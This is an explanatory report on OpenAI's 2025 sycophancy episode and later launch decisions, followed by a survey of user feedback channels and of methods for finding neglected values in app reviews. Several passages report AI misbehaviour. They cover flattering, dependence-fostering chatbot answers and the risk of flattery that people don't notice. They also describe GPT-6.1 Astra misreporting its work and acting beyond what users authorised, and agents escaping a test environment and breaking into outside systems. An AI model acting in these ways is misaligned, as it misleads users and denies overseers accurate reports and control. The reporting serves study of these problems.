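In its longer account, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before. On this view, honesty and emotional independence mattered more as the product's use changed. But some people at OpenAI had recognised the danger years earlier. In 2020, its researchers looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and found users who seemed to depend on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

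### What the rollback restored

The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI described as having "more balanced responses". GG was less sycophantic than HH, but it was also one of the updates that Altman had criticised. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the latest increase in sycophancy without fixing the underlying problem.

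The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases make it harder to regard excessive validation as a matter of taste. But they don't measure the harm done by the April update, which was available for only a few days, or show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

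### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done

OpenAI's longer account made six main commitments:

- *Launch decisions*: treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- *Early testers*: sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.
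- *Expert testing*: give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- *Better measurement*: improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests, including a specific evaluation for sycophancy.
- *The Model Spec*: test more thoroughly whether models follow it.
- *Communication*: announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The shorter account also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

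The clearest progress has been in measurement. For GPT‑5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, compares GPT‑5 with the most recent version of GPT‑4o. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT‑4o scored 0.145, the main GPT‑5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had failed to do in April. In a random sample of real answers, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT‑4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

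These are large improvements, but the percentages are relative, and OpenAI did not publish how common sycophancy was to begin with. If GPT‑4o had been sycophantic in 10% of its answers, a 69% reduction would leave about 3%, which would still be a very large number of answers across hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI also did not say whether it used the same method to score answers in training and in the tests. If it did, the model may partly have learned what that method rewards.

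*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, calls the reduction in blatant flattery a large short-term improvement, but warns that training against the visible behaviour may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The published scores can't rule this out, and users won't complain about flattery they don't notice.

Later evidence suggests that the new tests have lasted. OpenAI created more evaluation sets for an October 2025 update on sensitive conversations, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. In December it reported better results for GPT‑5.2 on emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. When OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite some users' attachment to it, the model still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to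 Silberling (2026), *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. Its release notes now cover many small changes, and in February 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally reduced the time one model spent thinking. A June 2025 note on voice mode lists known limitations, such as unexpected changes in pitch, but the notes on updates to GPT‑5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT‑5.5 Instant in May list none. The May note also doesn't mention sycophancy, though an announcement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* listed it among the improvements.

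The commercial pressure behind the April decision has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley's message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal and still refuse to launch a flattering model, but people who oppose the launch will have to argue against a target for user growth.

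### Can bad behaviour now stop a launch?

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This time the company credited its own monitoring rather than public complaints, but the monitoring caught the problem only after the update had reached users.

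The strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can block its launch came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the reports did not identify.

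Astra was also less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was finished, which users would probably have liked. But the same persistence could lead it to continue without permission or use outside tools unsafely, as Digital Trends explained in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI had released a model in April 2025 that pleased users despite doubts about its behaviour, but it held back the more capable Astra because of its behaviour, the day before its annual developer conference.

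The September decision was about whether the model was honest and stayed within its instructions, and deception was one of the problems that OpenAI had promised to treat as blocking. This also made it different from a delay over dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's pause of some of its work on Astra in August 2026 because of cybersecurity concerns. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) described that pause as possibly the first public slowdown of its kind.

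The sycophancy episode probably does not explain that decision. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, which gave the company other strong reasons to worry about a model that exceeded its authority. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, places alignment testing and close monitoring, which cover much more than an unpleasant personality, at the stage when staff start using a model internally, before its public release.

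The Astra case also tested the easier part of the 2025 promise, because OpenAI had poor results on formal evaluations and the possible harm included unsafe actions in the outside world. In April 2025, the formal results were good, and the only warning before launch came from people who thought the model felt wrong. OpenAI has promised to stop a launch in that situation too, but there is no public example of it doing so. The lack of an example is weak evidence that it never has, because a company has little reason to announce that it dropped a minor update nobody was expecting.

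## Through which channels do users give feedback, and what can each one reveal?

The ways a company lets users give feedback partly determine what it can learn about their values. In the sycophancy episode, thumbs ratings misled OpenAI, while complaints in users' own words helped expose the mistake.

| Channel | Who uses it | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Many users, especially frequent ones | Whether one answer pleased the user | The reason, and what the user was trying to do |
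| Preset categories | People willing to click again after voting | A problem the company has already named | Anything missing from the list |
| Free text | Fewer people, often with more experience of AI | Any concern, in the user's own words | The views of people who won't write |
| Reports of harm | People who think a problem is serious and can find the form | A severe or possibly illegal case | Milder wrongs, such as being patronised |
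| Support complaints | People who want a reply or a remedy | What went wrong and what it cost them | Concerns that no support agent could settle |
| App reviews | People addressing the company and other customers in public | A judgement of the whole product, including reasons for leaving | Usually, the conversation behind the complaint |
| Surveys | People the company selects, including quiet users | Regret, satisfaction and specific bad experiences | Anything nobody thought to ask |
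| Interviews | A few people with time to talk | Reasons, circumstances and vague unease | How common a concern is |
| Reactions in conversation | Most users, often without meaning to give feedback | Corrections, repeated requests and irritation | Silent disappointment |

The row on support complaints rests on how support desks usually work, not on a study of AI products.

### Thumbs and comment boxes

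Rating an answer takes one click and less thought than writing a comment. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 63% had said whether a regenerated answer was better than the original, but only 29% had written a comment.

Even the 152 people who wrote comments were mostly thinking about performance. In a weighted count of their motives, contributing to AI development scored 159 and reporting a technical problem scored 74. Expressing a social or ethical concern scored 32, the lowest of the five motives.

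Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's feedback form encouraged short, individual comments about performance. Each user commented privately on a single answer. Users could not use the form to discuss a problem or complain as a group, and they could not revise a comment if they changed their minds. People who did not use ChatGPT could not comment, even if somebody else's use of it affected them.

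Some wrongs are invisible to any one user. Suppose a chatbot suggests lower salaries to women than to men with the same experience. A woman who receives one of these suggestions may find it reasonable and give it a thumbs-up. She would discover the problem only by comparing answers with other people, which the feedback form does not let her do.

The survey does not prove that the form caused the focus on performance, because nobody compared the form with a different one. ChatGPT's comment window already had a checkbox for harmful answers, and OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of new risks. ChatGPT had been out for only six months, so perhaps most people cared more about whether it worked. The sample also isn't representative. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and the researchers recruited some of them through AI forums.

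OpenAI gave people little reason to think a longer comment was worth the effort, since only 17 of the 152 had received any follow-up. About a fifth of all respondents had posted feedback elsewhere, most often on X, where other users could reply. Cooper and Zafiroglu could not tell whether these discussions ever reached the people developing ChatGPT.

The form has also become more structured. In late 2022 OpenAI ran a competition for free-form reports of risks and harms. By May 2024, people who clicked thumbs-down saw a list of categories instead of the earlier empty text box. Categories are quicker for users and easier for the company to count, but someone has to choose them in advance.

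### Why serious complaints bypass the thumbs

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) produced the most detailed study of these forms, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, in a collaboration with eBay. They began by inspecting 40 products with generative AI features in March 2025. Eight, including AI assistants from Yelp and Walmart, had no way to give feedback on those features. The other 32 did, but many of their forms were slightly altered versions of ordinary satisfaction surveys or bug reports.

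Next, 24 eBay employees assessed the existing forms in 12 products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. The employees included designers, product managers, engineers, and legal and privacy specialists. Each rated three products against 11 criteria, such as whether users could easily find the form, understand it and report an ethical problem. They criticised cold wording and jargon like "overactive refusal". Most forms also did not explain what would happen to the feedback. Forms for legal problems tended to be the most laborious, with extra steps and far too much text.

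Finally, 13 eBay users tried a clickable prototype in one-hour video interviews. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature and imagined that something had gone wrong, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive answer. They then thought aloud while using the prototype to show how they would tell eBay.

People who imagined getting an unhelpful or irrelevant answer easily chose the thumbs buttons. But some who imagined a more serious problem passed over the buttons at first, especially if they thought they were only for voting. They looked through menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. Some wanted to tell the chatbot itself because they expected that to lead to a proper exchange.

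A thumbs-down is a natural response to a dull product description, but seems inadequate for one that insults an ethnic group, so a company that counts only thumbs-downs could miss a disproportionate share of its worst problems. A simple label can help, since many participants understood from the words "Give feedback" that the thumbs led to a form.

Users who do open the form may not find a category for their concern. Every list of categories that Frik and colleagues inspected covered performance, such as relevance and accuracy, but only some covered bias, harm or offensive content. Some products put these options in a second menu or a separate reporting form. A user who sees only performance categories may not realise that they can report bias, or may conclude that the company isn't interested. Frik and colleagues therefore expect some of these concerns to be under-reported.

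That is plausible, but they did not measure it by comparing reports from forms with and without the missing options. Adding an option may not be enough either, since ChatGPT's form already had a checkbox for harm and few of its commenters had ethical motives.

Users also have to understand the options. Some participants could not see how "Stereotyping or bias" would apply to eBay, and those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". "Unsafe" mainly made people think of physical danger. Many were reluctant to choose the legal and privacy categories because they doubted they could recognise a violation.

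Frik and colleagues recommend combining some of the options, for example into "Offensive or biased". This may suit a shopping site, but it could hide the salary problem described above. A lower salary estimate for women can be politely worded, and a user who was not offended might skip the combined option.

Working with one company limits the study. The experts all worked for eBay, and the prototype's testers were all eBay customers aged 36 to 70. Only one of the testers used eBay's AI features daily. A shopping assistant also raises different concerns from a chatbot that people consult about their health or marriage.

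eBay had an interest in the results too. It funded the research, employed two of the four authors, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The two authors from outside eBay ran and analysed the user tests, which reduces the risk of bias in that part.

A more important limit for finding overlooked values is that the researchers supplied the problems. The tests show how people might report a concern already described to them, but not whether users would recognise a new one or bother to report it after a real and upsetting experience.

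### Reports, support desks and app reviews

A separate form for reporting harm lets a company send a single severe case straight to a trained person instead of waiting for a pattern in the ratings. But users will fill in the form only if they decide that what happened was a violation. Someone who felt patronised by ChatGPT's questions about an archery calculation would probably not file a harm report.

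Support complaints suit people who want an answer, and an agent can ask them what happened. But the agent's job is usually to settle that customer's case. If the parking app's support team refunded the driver who subscribed by accident, it could close the complaint and leave the confusing screen unchanged. To learn about the value at stake, the company would have to record why the driver complained as well as how the complaint was resolved.

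App reviews are less constrained than a form about a single answer. The disabled driver didn't have to find a category for disability before explaining why the parking app was useless. Reviewers can also object to the price, the adverts or the whole idea of the product, and people who have stopped using an app can still explain why. However, if a reviewer calls a chatbot "manipulative", the company often can't find the conversation to check what the chatbot said.

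Some important feedback arrives outside official channels. The people who wrote to Sam Altman in March 2025 about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT weren't complaining, so they had no reason to file a harm report or contact support. A company needs a way to pass such messages to people who can recognise a problem in them.

### Why recommender platforms added surveys

Social media and video companies faced a similar problem well before chatbots became popular. Their *recommender systems*, the algorithms that choose what each person sees, mostly ranked items by *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, sharing or watching. These systems receive enormous amounts of engagement data, but people do not always value what they click on.

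YouTube first tried to improve on clicks as a measure by adding viewing time, and views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change because it thought viewers would get more value, but then found that viewing time was flawed too, since someone might stay up late watching random videos and regret it the next day. YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos to estimate how much of their time they considered well spent.

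*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why behaviour is a poor guide to what people value. People have cognitive biases, lack information, or settle for what is available because they have stopped expecting better. The same behaviour can also mean different things for different groups. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate their satisfaction.

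Surveys have since become common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts, with seven major platforms represented. Five of the seven used surveys about individual items. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by how it predicted users would answer a question about whether a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

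Surveys can also reveal experiences that automated systems miss. Platforms use classifiers to detect harassment, but whether a message is harassing can depend on who sent it or what happened earlier, and users may define harassment differently from the platform. Meta asked people whether they had experienced bullying, along with other problems, in the past seven days. Asking users this comes close to finding an overlooked value, because a platform may have a rule against harassment but measure it in a way that misses what its users mean by the word.

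Another advantage of surveys is that the company can select people at random. Someone who never clicks thumbs-down may still answer a question, although those who answer can differ from those who don't. Getting answers is often hard. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes a news service that used weekly surveys to reach people who rarely reacted to its recommendations, but very few of its users engaged with the surveys.

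Surveys also produce far less data than behaviour does. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) puts the difference at orders of magnitude, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) still describes survey answers as extremely sparse. Many platforms compensate by training a model to predict how users who weren't surveyed would have answered. One platform at the experts' workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. A platform that ranks by predicted satisfaction is therefore using a very rough guess.

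Survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Participants in the workshop had found that asking people whether a post angered them could produce quite different answers from asking whether it would anger others. Broad questions are hard to learn from, because even large changes to ranking seldom measurably affected general well-being. Narrower questions, such as whether teenagers had received unwanted contact from strangers, were more informative.

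Somebody has to suspect a problem before they can write a narrow question about it. Companies may also choose questions for their own purposes. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change.

Open-ended interviews are better than surveys for finding out what to ask. The interviews by Balepur and colleagues revealed errors that their tests had missed. A survey could then have measured how often each error occurred among a larger group of users.

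### Reactions in conversation, and a form that users can change

Chatbot users can give feedback in their replies to the system, which most recommender platforms don't allow. They correct the chatbot, repeat a request, or tell it that an answer was insulting. People give this *naturally occurring feedback* without looking for a form. Some of the eBay users wanted to report serious problems directly to the chatbot, so a company that reads only its feedback forms may miss complaints already in its conversation logs.

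These reactions are often ambiguous. A second message may mean that the first answer failed, or that it interested the user enough to continue. To tell these apart, *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations together with users' own accounts of what they wanted and what they got.

MonitrLLM is a free browser extension that works alongside ChatGPT. To report a conversation, a user describes it, states its purpose, explains how it went, links to the transcript, and rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The code is open, so a community can host its own version and change the questions. For instance, an association of disabled students could ask its members whether ChatGPT's advice assumed they could walk to every appointment, even if OpenAI had not foreseen the concern or did not think it worth asking about.

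In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. The average score was high, at 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 of the conversations (23%) the student's comments or score indicated that it had not met their goal.

Students reported failure in 30% of the conversations with follow-up messages, compared with 12% of those without. Follow-up messages are therefore a useful warning sign, but most conversations with them still succeeded. A transcript could also make a conversation look more successful than the student found it. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a score of 4, but commented that ChatGPT "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". Another gave up on a coding problem because continuing was too much work, but a company looking only at the log might have assumed that the student had finished.

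Students chose which conversations to report, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails them. The pilot also did not test the most promising part of the design, because the researchers wrote the questions themselves. Their categories of failure covered problems such as misunderstandings and factual errors, but not privacy, respect or fairness. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a real community project should involve its members in deciding what to measure, but even then the company could ignore the results.

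### Leaving room for concerns nobody foresaw

No study has compared forms by how many unforeseen concerns they bring to light. Still, the evidence suggests several features that should help:

- *An open text box for everyone.* Users should be able to write a comment whichever category they choose. Frik and colleagues found that the label "Do you have any other feedback?" made some people think the box was only for problems missing from the list. They suggest "Do you have any additional comments?" instead.
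- *An "Other" option with space to explain.* Without the space, a company can learn that its list is incomplete but not what is missing.
- *Plain categories for bias and harm.* These remind users that the company wants to hear about more than accuracy. Frik and colleagues advise keeping them even if people rarely choose them, since a rare report may still be important.
- *A visible route for serious problems.* A "Report a problem" link gives people somewhere to go if a thumbs-down seems too trivial.
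- *A question about purpose.* A user who explains what they were trying to do can reveal that a fluent, accurate answer was useless to them.
- *A way to add to feedback later.* The eBay prototype let people withdraw a comment for six seconds. That helps with mistakes, but flattery may take weeks to become worrying.
- *Access for groups and non-users.* An association could submit a pattern that none of its members could see alone, and people affected by somebody else's use of a chatbot could describe what happened to them.

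Adding all of this to one form would make it so long that many people would give up. The written parts should be optional, so that a user can still send just a thumbs-down. Questions about purpose could go to a small random sample of users, while groups and non-users could have a separate page.

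## How is a neglected value found in a large body of feedback?

A popular app can receive thousands of reviews a day, so companies need software to sort them before anyone reads them. Analysts can search for complaints that match a list of values, or start with the complaints and see what concerns emerge. The choice matters most when nobody at the company has thought of the value, because the list may then omit it.

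In an invented review of an AI writing app, a user writes, "I asked it to fix the grammar in my cover letter and it rewrote the whole thing. The letter is good, but it doesn't sound like me." The reviewer wants to keep their own voice. If the developers tested the app for grammar, clarity and a professional tone, the new letter would pass all three tests.

### Matching reviews to a dictionary of values

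Obie and colleagues, who studied the parking app's reviews, built one of the earliest systems for matching reviews to values automatically. They collected the latest 2,000 reviews for each of 12 apps on Google Play, including TikTok, Minecraft and Telegram, though one parking app had only 607. After they discarded reviews of one or two words, 22,119 remained. Their program processed each review in four steps:

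1. It corrected the spelling, removed common words such as "this" and "is", and cut the rest down to their stems, so that "controls" and "controlling" counted as the same word.
2. It scored the review's sentiment from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), mainly by adding up scores for individual words.
3. It compared the review with a dictionary of words for 50 of Schwartz's values, including synonyms and antonyms. For example, "confined" pointed to freedom and "fraud" to honesty.
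4. It recorded a violation if words for one value made up at least 5% of the review and the sentiment was neutral or negative.

The 5% rule was meant to stop a single stray word from deciding the result, but it does this only in reviews longer than 20 words. In a review of 20 words or fewer, one word is at least 5% of the text.

The program would probably miss the complaint about the cover letter. Sentiment tools usually count "good" and "like" as positive words, so the program might classify the review as praise. Even if it didn't, "doesn't sound like me" contains no word that obviously names a value.

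To measure the program's accuracy, two researchers labelled 709 reviews by hand. The program's *precision* was 0.69, meaning 69% of the violations it reported matched the researchers' labels. Its *recall* was 0.83, meaning it found 83% of the violations they had labelled.

Across all the reviews, the program flagged 5,851 violations, which Obie and colleagues give as 26.5% of the sample. Of these, 35.3% were violations of benevolence and 25.6% of self-direction, while tradition and conformity made up less than 1% each. Other users gave the most likes to reviews reporting violations of benevolence and self-direction.

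The detailed counts suggest that fewer than a quarter of reviewers had ethical complaints. Most of the violations seem to be complaints that an app was unhelpful, annoying or confusing. Three values, helpfulness (1,667), pleasure (876) and curiosity (792), made up 57% of the violations. One example listed under curiosity came from someone who couldn't work out how to delete notes. Honesty (339), privacy (103), independence (62), equality (14) and social justice (13) together made up only 9%, and the example given for social justice is a complaint about unfair dice rolls in a game.

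The program could also put a serious complaint in the wrong category. Obie and colleagues introduce the disabled driver's review as an example of lost independence, but their table of results lists it under helpfulness, presumably because the driver had expected the app to be "very helpful". Someone who read only the totals would see another complaint about an unhelpful app and miss the loss of independence.

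### Correcting the count

A program that makes mistakes gives a biased estimate of how common violations are. If its error rates are known, the estimate can be corrected:

- *Remove the false alarms.* If 69% of the 5,851 reported violations are real, there are about 4,037 real ones among them.
- *Add the ones it missed.* If those 4,037 are 83% of all real violations, the total is about 4,864.
- *Divide by the number of reviews.* 4,864 out of 22,119 is 22%.

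Equivalently, 0.265 × 0.69 / 0.83 ≈ 0.22. The correction is fairly small because the false alarms and the misses partly cancel out.

The 22% depends on two assumptions. One is that the error rates from the 709 labelled reviews apply to the whole sample. Precision falls as violations become rarer, because the program has more violation-free reviews to flag by mistake. If violations were more common in the labelled reviews than in the full sample, precision in the full sample would be below 0.69, and 22% would be too high.

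The other assumption is that the program flagged 5,851 reviews. It could assign several values to one review, yet the totals for the individual apps and values also add up to 5,851. So either every flagged review received exactly one value, or Obie and colleagues counted violations and described them as reviews. If the average flagged review had 1.2 violations, for instance, the program would have flagged about 22% of reviews instead of 26.5%, and the corrected figure would be about 18% instead of 22%. Obie and colleagues also do not specify whether they measured precision and recall for whole reviews or for individual value labels. The corrected figure of 22% is best treated as a rough estimate of how often reviewers mention any value on a very broad list.

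### From word lists to language models

Searching feedback with a word list returns some irrelevant comments and misses some relevant ones, because people can use a listed word innocently or describe a problem without using one. Sorathiya and Ginde (2025), in *CMER*, give the example of an investment app user who mentioned "social security" while complaining about a fault in uploading documents. An earlier study had treated the phrase as a sign of a privacy concern.

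CMER replaces the word list with two language models. The first performs *natural language inference*, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sorathiya and Ginde wrote 17 statements based on known privacy and security risks in finance apps, such as "The app collects more financial data than necessary". The model estimated how likely each statement was to follow from a review. They kept a review if one statement scored above 0.85 or at least three scored above 0.75. They then used a second model, Llama 3.1, to check whether each remaining review was about privacy or security, running it five times per review and taking the majority answer.

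They tested the system on 3,519 reviews that earlier researchers had labelled, 1,058 of which were about privacy or security. The first model kept 927 of the 1,058, but also 878 irrelevant reviews. The second model kept 896 of the 927 and removed about two thirds of the irrelevant ones. Together, the two models found about 85% of the relevant reviews, and 75% of the reviews they flagged were relevant.

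The 17 statements about finance worked better than 31 general ones about privacy. The first model's precision was 0.51 and its recall 0.88 with the finance statements, compared with 0.46 and 0.80 with the general ones. People worry about different things in different kinds of app, so a general list can miss the privacy concerns of people with money in an account.

Sorathiya and Ginde then ran the system on 382,432 one-star and two-star reviews to find complaints the earlier study's keywords had missed. The first model kept 14,678 of them and the second 3,160. Human readers confirmed 2,178, about twice as many as the earlier study had labelled. One reviewer complained that an app stayed logged in after hours of inactivity. Another was uneasy that an app knew their total wealth and which banks they used.

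These 2,178 reviews are less than 0.6% of those searched, so reading a few hundred reviews at random would have turned up only one or two. But nobody read the roughly 368,000 reviews that the first model rejected, so it is unclear how many complaints the system missed.

If somebody had written the statement "The app changes the user's writing more than they want", CMER could match the cover letter complaint to it, even though the two share hardly any words. With only the 17 statements about financial data, it would discard the complaint. Language models are much better than dictionaries at recognising different ways of expressing a concern, but somebody still has to list the concern.

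*Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews* (Sorathiya and Ginde, 2026), a survey of 37 studies, found that keyword searches were still the main way to find relevant reviews. Only one study used natural language inference to find them. More than half of the studies covered privacy and security, while at most about a third covered fairness or accountability. Sorathiya and Ginde attribute this difference to researchers concentrating on the concerns that are technically easiest to measure. Only four studies analysed reviews in languages other than English.

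The survey itself relied on a list of search terms covering privacy, security, accessibility, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety. It may therefore have missed studies of other complaints, such as those about lost dignity or creative control. The survey is good evidence of how researchers study the seven listed concerns, but it can't show which other values they have neglected.

### Why a fixed list cannot find a missing value

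A program that matches complaints to a list of values can only ignore a complaint about an unlisted value or assign it to the closest listed one. If the people who labelled the test reviews used the same list, the program's accuracy scores won't reflect either mistake, so it could have a recall of 100% and still miss every complaint about the unlisted value.

The list may also have gaps for reasons unrelated to what users care about. Obie and colleagues left out eight of Schwartz's 58 values, including protecting the environment and unity with nature, because they could not find suitable single words for them. If users had complained about an app's effect on the environment, the program could not have identified the value involved.

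Even a list that covers every human value can be too broad to reveal a particular concern. Schwartz's ten categories are meant to cover the whole range, and the wish to sound like oneself would fit under self-direction. But so would the complaint from the reviewer who wanted to choose a colour for each calendar event. A company that counted both under self-direction would not learn that its writing app was stopping people from sounding like themselves.

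Lists are still useful for tracking known concerns. A company that already worries about privacy needs to know how often people complain about it and whether an update reduced the complaints, and a fixed list makes those counts comparable over time. Finding a value that nobody has named requires a method that doesn't specify in advance what to look for.

### Letting the categories come from the complaints

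The oldest such method is *open coding*. Researchers read feedback without choosing categories in advance, and give each complaint a short label in their own words. They then merge similar labels into themes and check the themes against the feedback. Balepur and colleagues used this kind of reading to find the nine errors that their automated tests had missed.

An open coder might label the cover letter complaint "doesn't sound like me", and later read that somebody's emails "all sound the same now" and that a tutor had asked whether a student wrote their own essay. These users have different problems and none of them mentions authenticity, but the coder could see that they share this concern and name it.

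The main drawback of reading feedback by hand is that people can read only a small part of it. Suppose one review in 1,000 mentions a concern. A random sample of 500 reviews has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 reviews. Even then, a single example may not be enough for a reader to recognise a pattern.

Researchers often filter feedback by keyword before they read it, which brings back the problem of the fixed list. Of the 37 studies in Sorathiya and Ginde's survey, 18 had people sort the reviews by hand, but about ten of those first filtered the reviews by keyword. The readers could name new themes only in the reviews that matched the keywords.

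*Clustering* covers far more feedback. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups texts whose numbers are close, and a person or a language model names each group.

In *What Users Value and Critique*, Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) clustered feedback from reviews of 292 apps with AI features. They started with 2.2 million English reviews and used a language model to pick out 894,000 that discussed those features. Since one review can contain both praise and criticism, they had the model split each review into pairs before clustering. Each pair consisted of a feature the reviewer mentioned, in at most three words, and the reviewer's attitude to it. Two people checked 213 of these pairs and agreed that 92% were valid.

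From the cover letter complaint, the model might extract "letter quality: positive" and "rewrites everything: negative". This improves on a single sentiment score for the whole review, which might have classed it as praise. More than 41,000 of the reviews contained both positive and negative points.

The model extracted 1.1 million pairs, which the researchers grouped into 18 positive and 15 negative topics. Scanning problems were the largest negative topic, appearing in 62,598 reviews. Other common complaints were about languages, voice features, wrong answers to maths problems, and the cost of subscriptions. Censorship was the only topic that clearly suggested a dispute over values. It appeared in 19,582 reviews and had the fewest distinct complaints of any negative topic. There was no topic for privacy, honesty or fairness.

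Perhaps users of these apps mostly care about whether the features work. But the method would also tend to hide other concerns:

- *Scope.* The researchers told the model to ignore anything unrelated to AI features, so it may have dropped complaints about data collection or misleading adverts.
- *Short labels.* Three words can record that an app rewrites everything, but not why this bothered the user.
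- *Large groups.* The 15 negative topics contain about 98,000 distinct complaints, or more than 6,500 each on average. The algorithm puts every complaint into some group, so a rare concern disappears into a larger one.
- *The number of groups.* The researchers chose it with a score that rewards compact, well-separated groups. A small group of unusual complaints does little to improve that score.

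Some complaints about values may therefore be grouped under technical labels. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) includes a review of a photo app in which the user complains that it showed a dark-skinned friend as white, and that they tried five times. A clustering algorithm could easily group this with complaints about poor image quality, although it is also about fair treatment. Somebody has to read examples from each group, especially those furthest from its centre, instead of relying on the group's label.

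AlMulla and colleagues used a language model to identify topics in more than a million reviews of 171 generative AI apps. Their best set-up was 91% accurate in manual checks. Emotional connection was among the ten most prominent topics, as was the AI's performance. Early reviewers often wrote about the novelty of an emotional conversation with an app, while later ones raised dependency and addiction.

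A company that tracked only the number of comments on the topic could have missed that change. If it counted emotional connection as a benefit, it might even have welcomed the increase. Rereading a sample of comments from each topic every few months would help, because what people mean by a topic can change while its name stays the same.

### Looking for what existing frameworks leave out

Analysts can also combine the two approaches by using a list to set aside familiar concerns and then examining what remains. Rahman and Chaudhry (2026) tried this in *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps*, using 65,948 reviews of five chatbots: Wysa, Woebot, Youper, Sintelly and Elomia.

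The researchers first used *topic modelling*, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same reviews. One of the 35 topics, for example, included "talk", "someone", "feel" and "friend". A language model then compared each topic's words with principles from existing ethical frameworks, such as privacy and autonomy. If a topic's similarity to a principle exceeded 0.5, they grouped it under that principle. Otherwise they marked it as possibly new and examined it themselves.

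They ended up with 11 established principles and 11 concerns they call emergent, including emotional dependency, cultural sensitivity and digital fatigue. By their count, emotional dependency came up in 8.3% of reviews, usually negatively. They conclude that existing frameworks are not enough for modern AI apps.

The results support a weaker conclusion. Some of the "emergent" concerns are not new, since explainability and lawfulness appear in the researchers' table of existing frameworks. A topic can also fall below the 0.5 threshold because its words are vague, even if the value it expresses is familiar.

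The links between words and values are often hard to accept. The topic that Rahman and Chaudhry connect with emotional dependency includes "chat", "bot", "response" and "friendly", which people could use to describe any pleasant chatbot. They assign another topic, with words like "thank", "developer" and "appreciate", to fairness, reasoning that paid features raise questions of fair access. The percentages therefore do not reliably measure how many people had each concern.

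Even so, emotional dependency is probably a real concern among these users, and two findings are better evidence of it than a list of words that includes "friendly". Haque and Rubya analysed 6,245 reviews of ten mental health chatbots and, according to Rahman and Chaudhry, found that people could become overly attached and prefer the app to friends and family. AlMulla and colleagues found a similar theme in a much wider range of apps.

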